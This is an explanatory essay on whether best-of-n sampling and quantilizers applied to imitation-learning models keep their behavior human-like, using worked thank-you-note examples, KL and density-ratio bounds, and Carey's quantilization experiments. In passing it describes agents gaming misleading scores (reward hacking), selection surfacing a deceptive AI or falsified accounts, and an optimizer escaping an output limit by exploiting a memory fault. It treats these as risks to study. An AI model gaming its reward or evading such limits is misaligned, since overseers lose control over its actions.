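# Whether choosing among an imitator's own samples keeps behavior human-like

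## Imitators, samples and selection

In imitation learning, a model learns to act by copying recorded examples of someone else's behavior. The people it copies are called demonstrators, and the resulting model is called an imitator. Imitators have driven cars and flown helicopters, and *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) also lists text generation as an application. The most familiar imitators are language models at the end of their first stage of training, when they have learned only to continue human text.

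Best-of-n sampling can improve an imitator's output without further training, by drawing many samples and keeping the one that scores best. Researchers disagree about whether the result is still human behavior. Some argue that it must be, because selection only picks from what the imitator already does. Others argue that an imitator departs from its demonstrators in its rare outputs, which strong selection finds.

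### How an imitator learns

An imitation learner sees what the demonstrator did and receives no reward for doing well. The most common method, behavior cloning, trains the learner to predict the demonstrator's next action from the current situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, which may be a word or part of one.

Suppose a model is trained on the thank-you notes a woman has written throughout her life. Given the opening of a note, the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word she actually wrote a little more probable. It repeats this for every word of every note.

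The usual penalty is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word she wrote. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. The loss is 0.69 nats if the model gave her word a probability of one half and 4.6 nats if it gave a probability of one hundredth, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

Because of this penalty, an imitator produces a probability distribution instead of a single best guess. Suppose she writes "Rose" after "Dear Aunt" seven times in ten and "Joan" the other three. A model that gives "Rose" 100% incurs an infinite penalty the first time she writes "Joan". A model that gives "Rose" 90% and "Joan" 10% has an average penalty of 0.76 nats, and one that splits them evenly averages 0.69. The average is lowest, at 0.61, when the model gives them 70% and 30%, her true frequencies. Minimizing log loss therefore pushes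 the model toward her habits in their actual proportions, including the less common ones.

To write a note, the program draws a word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next distribution. The probability of a whole note is the product of the probabilities of its words. So an imitator is also a distribution over complete notes, and each run is one sample from it.

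Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, describe two stages of training for chatbots. Pretraining is next-word prediction on large bodies of text. Post-training, typically by reinforcement learning, then adjusts the model to earn a reward. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, accordingly class all the leading language models as reinforcement learning agents that a penalty keeps close to a purely predictive base model. The base model is the imitator, and the dispute over selection is about what happens when someone chooses among its samples without changing it.

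### Choosing among samples

Suppose the woman wants to thank her aunt for a scarf. The imitator writes ten notes, and a friend reads them all and keeps the warmest. This is best-of-n with n = 10 and the friend as the scorer. The scorer could also be a reward model (a second model trained to predict human ratings), a program that checks answers, or the probability the imitator gave each sample. If a checking program returns only pass or fail, best-of-n succeeds whenever at least one of the n samples passes.

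The method is popular because it is easy to set up. It needs no extra training and works with almost any model, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes, though choosing from more samples can make the results worse if the scorer is flawed. It can also be effective. OpenAI's 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that for WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the web, choosing the best of 64 samples beat the company's reinforcement learning model. Even the best of four gave a clear gain in human preference.

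Suppose that out of every hundred notes, ninety are plain thanks, nine contain a joke, and one recalls a seaside holiday with the aunt that never took place. The woman would not write that last note, but the imitator has learned that her notes often mention shared memories, so it has made one up. The friend, who does not know the family history, finds the invented memories warmest, then the jokes, then the plain notes.

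| Kind of note | Share of single samples | Share after best-of-10 | Times as likely as before | Share after best-of-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain thanks | 90% | 34.9% | 0.39 | under 0.01% |
| With a joke | 9% | 55.6% | 6.2 | 36.6% |
| Invented holiday | 1% | 9.6% | 9.6 | 63.4% |

The last row shows a tail error, an output that the imitator rarely produces and the demonstrator would produce far less often or never.

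### Support, density ratio and KL divergence

The support of a distribution is the set of outputs to which it gives a probability above zero, however small. All three kinds of note are in the imitator's support, and so is any note with one chance in a trillion. A note in Portuguese is outside it if its probability is exactly zero, and then no number of samples will produce one. The sampling method also affects which outputs can occur. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) point out in *MAUVE* that common sampling methods cut off the least likely words at each step, so some plausible human text can never appear.

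The density ratio of an output is its probability after selection divided by its probability before. The fourth column of the table gives this ratio for each kind of note. The ratio can never exceed the number of samples, which is ten here, and only outputs that started out rare can have large ratios. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which the scorer prefers. After n draws, the preferred output has probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so its density ratio stays below two however large n is.

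KL divergence summarizes the density ratios in one number, the average of their logarithms, weighted by each output's probability under the distribution named first. For best-of-10 in the table, it is 0.90 nats with the selected notes named first and the imitator second, and 0.67 with the order reversed, so the order has to be stated. OpenAI uses the divergence with the selected distribution first as a measure of how much optimization has been applied. Keeping only samples that fall in a set with probability one in a hundred gives a divergence of 4.6 nats. Under best-of-n, the divergence grows slowly with n, and reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples.

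The same average can compare the imitator with the demonstrator, and the order determines which of two faults it captures. Pillutla and colleagues put the imitator first to capture text that the model produces and people would not, and human text first to capture text that people produce and the model misses. Log loss corresponds to the second order. In the example of the two aunts, the model that assigned 90% and 10% had a loss 0.15 nats higher than the best possible model, and that excess is exactly the KL divergence with the demonstrator first. Training therefore directly penalizes an imitator for missing what the demonstrator writes. It penalizes invented holidays only indirectly, because probability assigned to them is unavailable for real notes.

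KL divergence can be infinite between two distributions that barely differ if their supports don't match. Chen and colleagues describe an event so rare that the training data may not contain it. A model that copies the observed frequencies then gives the event zero probability, which makes the divergence infinite when the demonstrator is the first argument. They also stress that nobody knows the true probabilities with which people write what they write, so researchers generally can't compute the divergence between people and an imitator. The divergence between an imitator and its own selected output is much easier to compute, since both come from the same model. Researchers can therefore measure quite precisely how far selection has moved from the imitator, but much less precisely how far the imitator was from the human before selection.

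### Three meanings of "human-like"

People who argue about whether selected output stays human-like often mean different things by the word.

An output is humanly possible, in the useful sense, if some person could have devised it. Being able to type it is not enough, since anyone with a keyboard and enough time can type any string. A working design that no person could have devised therefore fails the test, even though a person could copy it out. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) argue that a model that predicts humans cannot show abilities beyond those of any conceivable human. But they add that such a model could produce things beyond the abilities of everyone in its training data, because it might predict people who do not exist yet.

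Behavior may instead be humanly typical, meaning that people produce each output about as often as the model does. This is a claim about a whole distribution, so a single note cannot satisfy or violate it. In the terms above, the two distributions assign nearly the same probabilities, and the KL divergence between them is small. Anyone making this claim also has to say which people they mean, because a model can be typical of internet writers as a group but quite untypical of one careful woman.

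The output may also pass for human, meaning that people cannot tell it from human work. This depends on who is judging and for how long. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes experiments with nearly 500 participants, in which each interrogator chatted with a person and a language model at the same time and then named the human. After five minutes, interrogators picked the model GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it had instructions to play a particular character, and 36% of the time without them. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) cautions that such tests establish only a generic likeness, over a few minutes of text and with strangers as judges, and that judges with more experience of language models do better. The 73% is also evidence against typicality. Interrogators would have been right nearly three-quarters of the time if they had reversed every verdict,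 whereas they would have been right only about half the time either way if the model's conversation had been distributed just like the humans'.

A note about the invented holiday is human-like in some senses but not in others. A person could easily write one, and no reader outside the family would suspect it. But this woman would not write one, and such notes make up most of the output after best-of-100 selection.

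A perfect match in frequencies would also ensure the other two properties: the imitator would never do anything that people never do, and no judge could do better than chance. A close match does not ensure them, because an imitator can agree with its demonstrators almost everywhere and still give a little probability to things that none of them would ever do. Best-of-n deliberately gives up typicality, because it is used to get good notes more often than the woman writes them. Its defenders can still hope to keep the guarantee that every selected output is something a human might have done.

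### The dispute

The optimistic side starts from the claim that plain imitation is comparatively safe. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would then accept human extinction. An imitator that did both would be easy to tell from a person, whereas an advanced imitator should imitate well. They contrast imitation training, which aims at "indistinguishability from humans", with the training of long-term planning agents by reinforcement learning, which aims at as much competence as possible. They also answer six counterarguments, most of which imagine part of the imitator's internal computation taking over its output to pursue its own goals. Cohen and Hutter do not extend their case to selection among samples, and with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell they have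 raised doubts about strong optimization on top of a predictive model. The optimistic side extends the case by reasoning that if one sample is about as safe as a human, then ten samples are like ten humans' attempts at the task, and choosing the best attempt adds nothing new.

Adam Jermyn's post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) discusses quantilizers, which are agents that pick at random from the top fraction of a trusted distribution. Jermyn considers building one by sampling repeatedly from a model of human actions. With a single sample, the system returns what a good human would do, so it is very unlikely to take over the world and also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry. Jermyn thinks this version is probably nearly as safe as a human and not much more powerful.

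When there are many samples to choose from, the system can return the work of a biologist having the best insight of a lifetime, or of one more capable than anyone likely to be alive. The worry is that it can also return the work of a deceptive AI posing as that biologist, and Jermyn sees no clear way to prevent this. Pessimists add that imitators make errors even under good conditions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a well-trained base model should be expected to produce certain kinds of error even if its training text contained none, and that a model would need prohibitively large amounts of data to match the text's distribution exactly. A commenter on Jermyn's post argues that the purely statistical harm from selection may matter little, and that the greater danger is training data that was never safe, some of which may not be the work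 of the intended people.

Both sides can accept the arithmetic in the table of thank-you notes. They disagree about the last row, both on how much probability a good imitator assigns to things its demonstrators would never do and on whether a scorer would rank those things first.

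## The argument that selection stays within the imitator's behavior

The argument that selection keeps behavior human-like is easiest to assess for a perfect imitator, one that produces every output exactly as often as its demonstrators would. Real imitators are imperfect, but assuming a perfect one shows how much the argument can establish at best.

### A limit on rare outputs

Best-of-n can return a note only if it appears among the n samples. If each sample has probability p of being that note, the note appears at least once in n independent samples with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This is at most np, so no note's density ratio can exceed n. The same reasoning applies to any group of outputs. If the woman would insult her aunt in one note out of a million, best-of-10 returns an insult at most once in 100,000 notes, and best-of-1,000 at most once in 1,000.

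This derivation does not depend on the scorer. The limit would be the same if the friend who picks the notes were careless or even wished the aunt ill. This is the argument's main appeal, because designers can rarely list everything a flawed scorer might reward.

The limit holds only if n is fixed in advance. If someone instead keeps drawing until a note scores above a certain mark, and only one note in a million does, each note above the mark becomes a million times as likely.

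The limit holds for every scorer, but the actual probability of selecting an insulting note depends on how the scorer ranks the outputs. Beirami and colleagues show that, if no two outputs tie, best-of-n returns a given output with probability exactly Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ, where F is the share of the imitator's samples that score no higher than that output and F⁻ is the share that score strictly lower. In the worst case, the insulting notes rank above all others, and the probability of selecting one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If they rank below all others, the probability is pⁿ, which is 10⁻⁶⁰ for best-of-10 and a one-in-a-million insult.

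### The KL formula

The exact formula also yields the KL divergence between the selected outputs and the imitator. Suppose there are so many possible notes that each is very improbable, and that the friend never ranks two equally. Let u be the share of the imitator's notes that a given note outranks. Before selection, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. After selection, its density is nuⁿ⁻¹, which is also the note's density ratio. With n = 1,000, this ratio is 1,000 at the top of the ranking, and only notes in the top 0.7% become more likely.

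The divergence is the average of log(nuⁿ⁻¹) over selected notes, or log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That last average is −1/n, so the divergence is

log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 1,000, this is 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats.

Beirami and colleagues proved that this expression, which researchers had commonly treated as exact, is only an upper bound. In their example with two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the expression grows without limit as n increases. More generally, if the scorer's favorite output has probability ε, the divergence levels off at log(1/ε).

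The formula is nearly exact when the same output is unlikely to come up twice among the n samples. If no output has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With n = 1,000 and no output likelier than one in a billion, this bound is 0.002 nats. Long letters easily meet this condition, but yes-or-no answers do not. Ties between outputs also lower the divergence. For best-of-10, the formula gives 1.40 nats, but the divergence in the thank-you note example was 0.90 nats because the friend considered all notes of the same kind equally warm.

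A small divergence is a much weaker assurance than a limit on the density ratio, because it restricts only the average log ratio. A process whose only restriction was to stay within 5.9 nats of the imitator could produce an insult nearly half the time, even if the imitator produced it once in a million samples. Best-of-1,000 has the same divergence but would produce that insult at most once in a thousand responses. The optimistic argument therefore depends on the density ratio being at most n, which a small divergence alone does not guarantee.

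### Quantilizers

In the 2016 paper *Quantilizers*, Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned the same idea into a design for an agent that chooses from a "natural" distribution. An earlier post, *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, had suggested comparing a system's behavior with such a distribution to keep it away from strange edge cases.

A quantilizer needs a base distribution, a scorer, and a fraction q between 0 and 1. It ranks all outputs by score and keeps them from the top down until their total probability under the base distribution is q. If an output straddles the cutoff, only part of its probability counts. The quantilizer then picks one of the kept outputs at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. Each output above the cutoff becomes 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution, and each one below it becomes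 impossible. If the base distribution is an imitator, the quantilizer matches the imitator when q = 1. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer that always picks the highest-scoring output the imitator could produce.

Here is how quantilizers would treat the thank-you notes, with the friend's ranking unchanged:

| Kind of note | Imitator | Best-of-10 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
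| Plain thanks | 90% | 34.9% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| With a joke | 9% | 55.6% | 18% | 90% | 0% |
| Invented holiday | 1% | 9.6% | 2% | 10% | 100% |

Taylor's guarantee concerns hidden costs, which are harms that the scorer overlooks. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the work, gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. Taylor proved that a quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of acting from the base distribution. If human traders cause an average of $50 of hidden damage per decision, a 0.1-quantilizer over their decisions causes at most $500 on average, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most $5,000.

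The quantilizer picks each action with at most 1/q times the probability that the base distribution gives it. Multiplying each action's probability by its cost and adding up the results shows that the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the base distribution's expected cost. This bound holds for every cost function that is never negative, so it applies even when the true cost function is unknown.

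Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal in one sense. Suppose a designer wants the highest possible score but requires expected cost to stay within ten times the base level for any cost function. No action can then become more than ten times as likely, because all the cost might lie in that one action. The best policy under this cap makes the highest-scoring actions ten times as likely and drops the rest, which is what a 0.1-quantilizer does.

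Best-of-10 is subject to the same cap as a 0.1-quantilizer but gets less improvement from it. Beirami and colleagues showed that a best-of-n output outranks a fresh sample from the imitator with probability at most n/(n + 1), or 91% for n = 10. For a 0.1-quantilizer without ties, the figure is 95%. But best-of-n is very easy to run, while *Quantilization*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. With an imitator, though, one can approximate a quantilizer by drawing many samples and choosing at random among the top few.

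The optimality result assumes that the designer knows nothing about where the hidden costs lie. Someone who knew that the friend's top 1% of notes were all false could discard those and choose from the next 9%, which all contain jokes. Without that knowledge, q can be hard to choose, as the table shows. At 0.5 most notes are still plain, at 0.1 nine in ten contain a joke, and at 0.01 every note is false. If the only high-scoring actions are costly, no value of q gives a good result. A quantilizer that keeps every action scoring close to the maximum, instead of a fixed fraction of actions, is less likely to include mediocre actions but more likely to be left with only costly ones. One remedy is to set a task that people already know how to do safely, such as making a single paperclip with the tools provided, and to give no extra credit for going further. Many safe plans should then score near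 the maximum.

MIRI also objects that an agent that settles for a good-enough result might build a maximizer to do the work for it. A quantilizer has some protection against this. If people would hand the job to a maximizer one time in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer would do so at most one time in 10,000.

Tom Everitt and colleagues applied the idea to faulty rewards in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). In their simplest case, an agent visits every state, records the reward it observes there, and can then stay wherever it likes. In a few states, the observed reward is false. A maximizer might settle in one of these forever, whereas their quantilizing agent picks at random among the states with high observed rewards. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, and the agent sets its threshold near 0.97. When about 3% of states pass, at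 most about 3% of those can be corrupt, so the agent's average reward falls short of the best possible by at most about 0.06. The loss is small because corrupt states are rare and the agent has many others to choose from.

### What the guarantee requires

The guarantee limits a quantilizer's costs to a multiple of the base distribution's costs, so it keeps them to a multiple of the human level only if the quantilizer chooses from human behavior. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers in its analysis of why agents with many different goals tend to seek power, but those quantilizers choose from a uniform distribution over the available outcomes. The guarantee then compares their costs with those of acting at random.

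A model with enough information about the woman, including her mood that morning, might predict a single note with near certainty. All n samples would then be identical, and selection would change nothing. To get some variety, the designer could have the model predict what she would write under slightly different conditions, such as in a warmer room or just after reading a particular word, and pool the answers. Small changes like these are usually harmless, but imagining the wrong temperature would spoil advice about whether to take a coat.

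The expected cost of the base distribution also has to be small. Taylor's theorem requires a limit only on this average, although a commenter on Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* says that the guarantee depends on an upper limit to the hidden cost of each action, and Jermyn doubts that useful limits exist. The weaker requirement may not help much in practice. An action that people take once in a million times and that does a billion dollars of damage adds $1,000 to the average, but a designer could watch thousands of ordinary decisions without seeing it.

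The most restrictive assumption is that hidden effects are harmful or neutral. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined what happens without it. He splits the designer's true goal into an explicit reward, which the scorer measures, and an implicit reward, which it does not. The demonstrators may lose at most k of implicit reward on average. The idea is that a teacher can leave something out of the instructions only if the demonstrations show it.

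If no action has a hidden benefit greater than c, a quantilizer's expected true performance is at least its expected explicit reward minus

k/q + c(1 − q)/q.

When there are no hidden benefits, c is zero and this reduces to Taylor's result. With k = 2, a 0.1-quantilizer can lose up to 20 points of implicit reward, while plain imitation loses at most 2. Quantilizing therefore improves the guarantee only if it raises the explicit reward by more than 18 points.

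The second term in the formula exists because hidden benefits can cancel hidden costs in the demonstrations. If half of the demonstrated actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half have a hidden cost of 100, the demonstrations look harmless because the average is zero. But if the harmful half happens to score higher, a 0.5-quantilizer keeps only that half and incurs a hidden cost of 100 every time. MIRI's account similarly notes that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad.

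If hidden benefits are unlimited, the quantilizer loses its guarantee. Carey proved that if hidden costs are also unlimited, only exact imitation keeps any guarantee. If hidden costs are limited, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or choosing the action with the highest explicit reward, never from anything in between. These results matter most for systems with broad influence on the world, where nobody can rule out large hidden costs or benefits.

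Carey also compared quantilizers with methods that maximize a weighted sum of reward and similarity to the demonstrations. Such a method usually settles on one action. When actions are continuous, as with steering angles, any single action has probability zero under the demonstrations, so always choosing it exceeds any limit on the density ratio. The possible loss is then unlimited, even though the objective includes similarity to the demonstrations.

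### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a misleading score. To build them, Carey ranked recorded human attempts by score, kept the top fraction, and trained a model on those by behavior cloning, instead of choosing among samples from a finished imitator. Choosing first and imitating afterward has the same effect in theory, but it leaves fewer examples to learn from.

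In Mountain Car, a car has to climb out of a valley and reach a finish line as quickly as possible. The experimenter played it by hand 901 times. The misleading score rewarded the car for being far to the right, and a reinforcement learning agent trained on that score stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot is supposed to stay upright and move forward, but the score rewarded leaning forward at the ankle. People recorded 3,835 attempts. The reinforcement learning agent leaned forward and fell over.

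The third task was Video Pinball, with 380 recorded games from an existing collection. Players can run up points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it bounces indefinitely. Carey treated this trick as unwanted and penalized it in the true reward. The agent trained on the score alone learned to use the trick.

Quantilizers achieved a higher true reward than the reinforcement learning agents in all three tasks. In Hopper, the quantilizer trained on the top 1% of attempts also clearly beat plain imitation, but those that kept more of the attempts gained little over it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. According to the paper's abstract, quantilization outperforms the baselines, but it outperformed plain imitation only in Hopper.

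Video Pinball was the only task where Taylor's guarantee applied, since the bumper trick could only lower the true reward, so Carey expected quantilization to work best there in theory. The theorem limits the damage from hidden costs but doesn't promise an improvement over imitation, so the poor result doesn't contradict it. Carey points to two practical problems. The quantilizers learned from a limited set of recordings instead of the full distribution of human play, and the trained models only approximated what they were supposed to copy. The top 1% of 380 games is about four games, which is very little data for learning to play pinball from the screen. With five training runs per method, the experiments show that selection can beat optimizing a bad score, but they are weak evidence on whether it beats imitation.

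Later experiments in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) applied best-of-n itself to a 1.4-billion-parameter language model that had been trained to follow instructions but not on human preferences. The experimenters treated an existing reward model's judgments as correct and trained imperfect scorers on them. Where a scorer's errors mattered, the true reward rose with n up to a threshold and then fell. The experimenters also note that if a scorer always disagrees with the true reward, it is best to leave the original distribution unchanged, which is consistent with Carey's results for imitation.

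*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026) found a modest benefit from selection in models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. Without selection, the robot completed 43.8% of tasks safely. The experimenters then drew 75 candidate actions at a time and chose one at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely to be picked. This raised safe completion by about 8 to 9 percentage points, but most of the gain vanished when the scores had only a small influence on the choice. The paper also found that the top score was more likely to be an overestimate when there were more candidates.

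### How much the limit rules out

Even a perfect imitator's support might include every string that a person could type, so it means little that a selected output belongs to it. The protection comes from how small most of the probabilities are. Typing at random on a 27-key keyboard produces a given 100-character text with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴³. If a perfect imitator could reach some superhuman design only by that kind of luck, choosing from a billion samples would raise the probability to no more than 10⁻¹³⁴.

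So the argument is really a comparison between n and 1/p. The table gives the highest probability that best-of-n can assign to an event, depending on how often the event occurs in single samples:

| Probability in one sample | n = 10 | n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.001% | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.000001% | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

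The top rows contain things that people do. Suppose one accountant in a thousand would falsify the figures when asked to present a company's results in the best light. If the score depends only on the figures and rises with profit, best-of-100 returns falsified accounts 9.5% of the time and best-of-1,000 63% of the time. Each of these outputs is something a human accountant would have done, but a client who hired one accountant at random would face a risk of only one in a thousand.

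This weakens the comparison between ten samples and ten people's attempts. The attempts may be equally human, but picking the highest-scoring one favors whoever was willing to cheat. The same caution applies to Cohen and Hutter's observation that no human has ever gained total control over humanity. It is evidence that p is very small for a person acting normally, but it supports a similar conclusion about selected output only if n stays far below 1/p.

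The limit also applies to good outputs. If the imitator produces a brilliant proof once in a billion samples, best-of-1,000 finds one at most once in a million attempts. Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its imitator to the extent that it is more powerful. This holds for the worst-case limit, but good and disastrous outputs need not be equally rare. If one sample in 100 solves a problem and one in a billion would cause a disaster, best-of-1,000 with a reliable checker almost always finds a solution, while the probability of disaster is at most one in a million. Selection is both useful and safe when good outputs are this much more common than disastrous ones. A commenter replied to Jermyn that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that aren't imitators, in cases where the training distribution is safe and moderate selection is enough, and were never meant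 to make imitators safer.

Taylor proposed a way to avoid the tradeoff, called targeted impact. According to MIRI, the designer would specify a restricted domain in which the quantilizer must have low impact, without requiring low impact overall. Jermyn also couldn't see how this differs from ordinary quantilization.

### The objection about bits of choice

Another objection is that a quantilizer is just an optimizer that can make only a few choices. Choosing one item from a list of 1,024 takes ten yes-or-no decisions, or ten bits. A q-quantilizer does about as well as a perfect optimizer whose output is limited to log₂(1/q) bits, give or take a constant. On this view, if limiting an AI's output to a few bits is not enough to make it safe, quantilization is not enough either.

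An optimizer can match a quantilizer by choosing from a fixed list of random samples from the base distribution. About one in every 1/q samples belongs to the top fraction q, so the optimizer can find one early in the list and specify its position in about log₂(1/q) bits. The argument that a quantilizer can also match an optimizer assumes a base distribution of random strategies. If a program of b bits describes an excellent strategy, roughly one random strategy in 2ᵇ begins with that program. A quantilizer with q slightly below 1/2ᵇ must therefore do at least as well as the program. If a short program describes a disastrous plan that scores very highly, the quantilizer can find that plan too.

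The main reply is that the number of bits a task requires depends on the base distribution. Nearly all random signals to a coffee-making robot would leave it twitching on the floor, so a quantilizer over random signals needs an extremely small q before it makes any coffee. If people steering the robot with a joystick succeed about half the time, a 0.25-quantilizer over their attempts can do better using only two bits. It is equivalent to an optimizer that can only choose one of four human attempts. This equivalence to an optimizer is a serious problem for quantilizers over random strategies, but it makes quantilizers over human behavior look fairly safe.

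The equivalence also applies only to outputs. A powerful optimizer limited to two bits might still look for a way around the limit, for instance by exploiting a fault in the computer's memory. Drawing samples from an imitator and ranking them doesn't require such an optimizer.

Selecting with few bits also limits the benefits. Doubling the number of samples adds only one bit, and reaching 20 bits takes about a million samples. Jermyn thinks the computing power would probably be better used to train a larger model for longer. The bits can also add up if the system makes many selections in a row, such as choosing each sentence of a long document separately. According to MIRI, ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games.

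These counts assume that the imitator's probabilities match its demonstrators'. Selecting an action that people would take once in a billion times requires about 30 bits, but if the imitator takes it once in a thousand times, ten bits are enough.

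## Probability an imitator gives to things no human does

Best-of-n makes an output at most n times as likely as it was under the imitator. To know whether the result is still human-like, one has to compare it with the demonstrator instead, and that comparison involves two ratios:

selected ÷ demonstrator = (selected ÷ imitator) × (imitator ÷ demonstrator).

The number of samples limits how far selection can move behavior from the imitator's, but the imitator may already differ from the demonstrator. Suppose the woman would never insult her aunt, but the imitator does so in one note out of 10,000. If the friend likes insults best, best-of-1,000 returns one 9.5% of the time, which is within the limit of 10%.

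The optimistic argument therefore also requires that the imitator give very little probability to things its demonstrators would never do. A low training loss is weaker evidence for this than one might expect.

### Why every string is possible

At each step, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. An exponential is never zero, so every token has a positive probability in every context, as Aboulalaâ (2026) explains in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. A token that scores 20 points below another is about 500 million times less likely, but it can still come up. The probability of a whole string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the imitator gives every string a positive probability unless the sampling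 program cuts off unlikely tokens.

Training keeps the probability of most things no human does small, but log loss is much more sensitive to omissions than to additions. Suppose people mention the weather in 1% of their letters. An imitator that mentions it in only one letter out of 10,000 has an excess loss of about 0.036 nats, and one that never mentions it has an infinite excess loss. Now suppose 1% of an imitator's letters are ones no person would write, and the rest cover everything people write in the right proportions. Its excess loss is only 0.010 nats.

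That figure is the same whether the extra letters contain harmless gibberish or a plan for a disaster, because log loss penalizes them only through the probability they take from real letters. Aboulalaâ adds that a neural network cannot give probability only to the training texts, because its outputs vary smoothly, so neighboring texts receive some too. The network can write new text only because it gives those neighboring texts some probability.

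### How much a low loss allows

The relation between loss and non-human output can be stated exactly. Let k be the KL divergence KL(demonstrator ‖ imitator), and let m be the total probability the imitator gives to outputs the demonstrator never produces.

Imagine a corrected imitator that discards all of those outputs and scales up the rest to fill the gap. Every human output becomes 1/(1 − m) times as likely, so the divergence falls by exactly log(1/(1 − m)). Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove this equality in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*. A divergence is never negative, even for the corrected imitator, so k must have been at least log(1/(1 − m)) to begin with. Rearranging gives

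m ≤ 1 − e⁻ᵏ.

The imitator reaches this ceiling if it produces all human outputs in the right proportions and its only fault is the non-human output it adds.

The divergence k is measured over whole outputs, so the excess losses on individual tokens add up. An excess of 0.01 nats per token means that the model gives the human's actual next token, on geometric average, about 1% less probability than it should. Over 500 tokens, the excess totals 5 nats, which puts the ceiling at 99.3%. Up to that share of the imitator's outputs could contain something no human would write, even though the loss per token seems excellent.

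If the excess is only 0.001 nats for the entire output, the imitator gives at most 0.1% probability to outputs no human would produce. Best-of-1,000 can raise that probability from 0.1% to 63% if the scorer ranks such outputs above all others.

More generally, each sample has a probability of at least e⁻ᵏ of being something the demonstrator might produce, so the probability that n samples include a non-human output is at most 1 − e⁻ⁿᵏ:

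| Excess loss over the whole output | 1 sample | 10 samples | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nats | 99.3% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1 nats | 9.5% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 0.001 nats | 0.1% | 1.0% | 63% |
| 0.00001 nats | 0.001% | 0.01% | 1.0% |

These figures are upper bounds. The model that began letters to "Aunt Rose" too often had an excess loss of 0.15 nats, which would allow up to 14% non-human output. It produced none, because its only mistake was to use two human openings in the wrong proportions. Nobody can tell from the loss alone whether a model has made this kind of mistake or the dangerous mistake of giving probability to things no human does. Nor can anyone calculate k for human text, since nobody knows the true probabilities. If a better model has a lower loss on the same text, the worse model's excess is at least the difference, but no such comparison gives a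 maximum.

The ceiling hardly changes if humans produce an output very rarely rather than never, which matters because a person could type almost any string. With an excess of 0.001 nats, something that people do once in a million times can still make up about 0.1% of the imitator's output, a thousand times the human rate.

### Why closeness does not carry over

Selected outputs can be close to the imitator's, and the imitator's close to the demonstrator's, without the selected outputs being close to the demonstrator's. This is possible because KL divergence, unlike distance on a map, does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Cohen and colleagues prove this with an example that amounts to choosing whether to press a button.

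The demonstrator never presses the button, while the imitator and the final system each press it with probability 0.5%. The final system behaves identically to the imitator, so the divergence between them is zero. The divergence between the demonstrator and the imitator, with the demonstrator first, is −log(0.995), or about 0.005 nats. But the divergence between the final system and the demonstrator, with the final system first, is infinite, because the system sometimes does something the demonstrator never does. The same construction works for any tolerance ε up to 1. If the imitator and the final system both press the button with probability ε/2, the first two divergences stay below ε.

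In this proof, the final system is just the imitator, so the problem exists before any selection. Selection can make it worse, since best-of-100 presses the button 39% of the time if the scorer favors pressing it.

The divergence is infinite because the imitator gives some probability to an action the demonstrator never takes, however small that probability is. If the demonstrator pressed the button once in a million times, the divergence would be only about 0.04 nats. The order of the two distributions matters more in practice. Cohen and colleagues note that imitation can be expected to make the divergence small only when the demonstrator's distribution comes first, but a guarantee against non-human behavior requires a small divergence with the system's distribution first. They consider this a quick observation and go on to prove a more worrying theorem about unfamiliar situations.

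### A test with known probabilities

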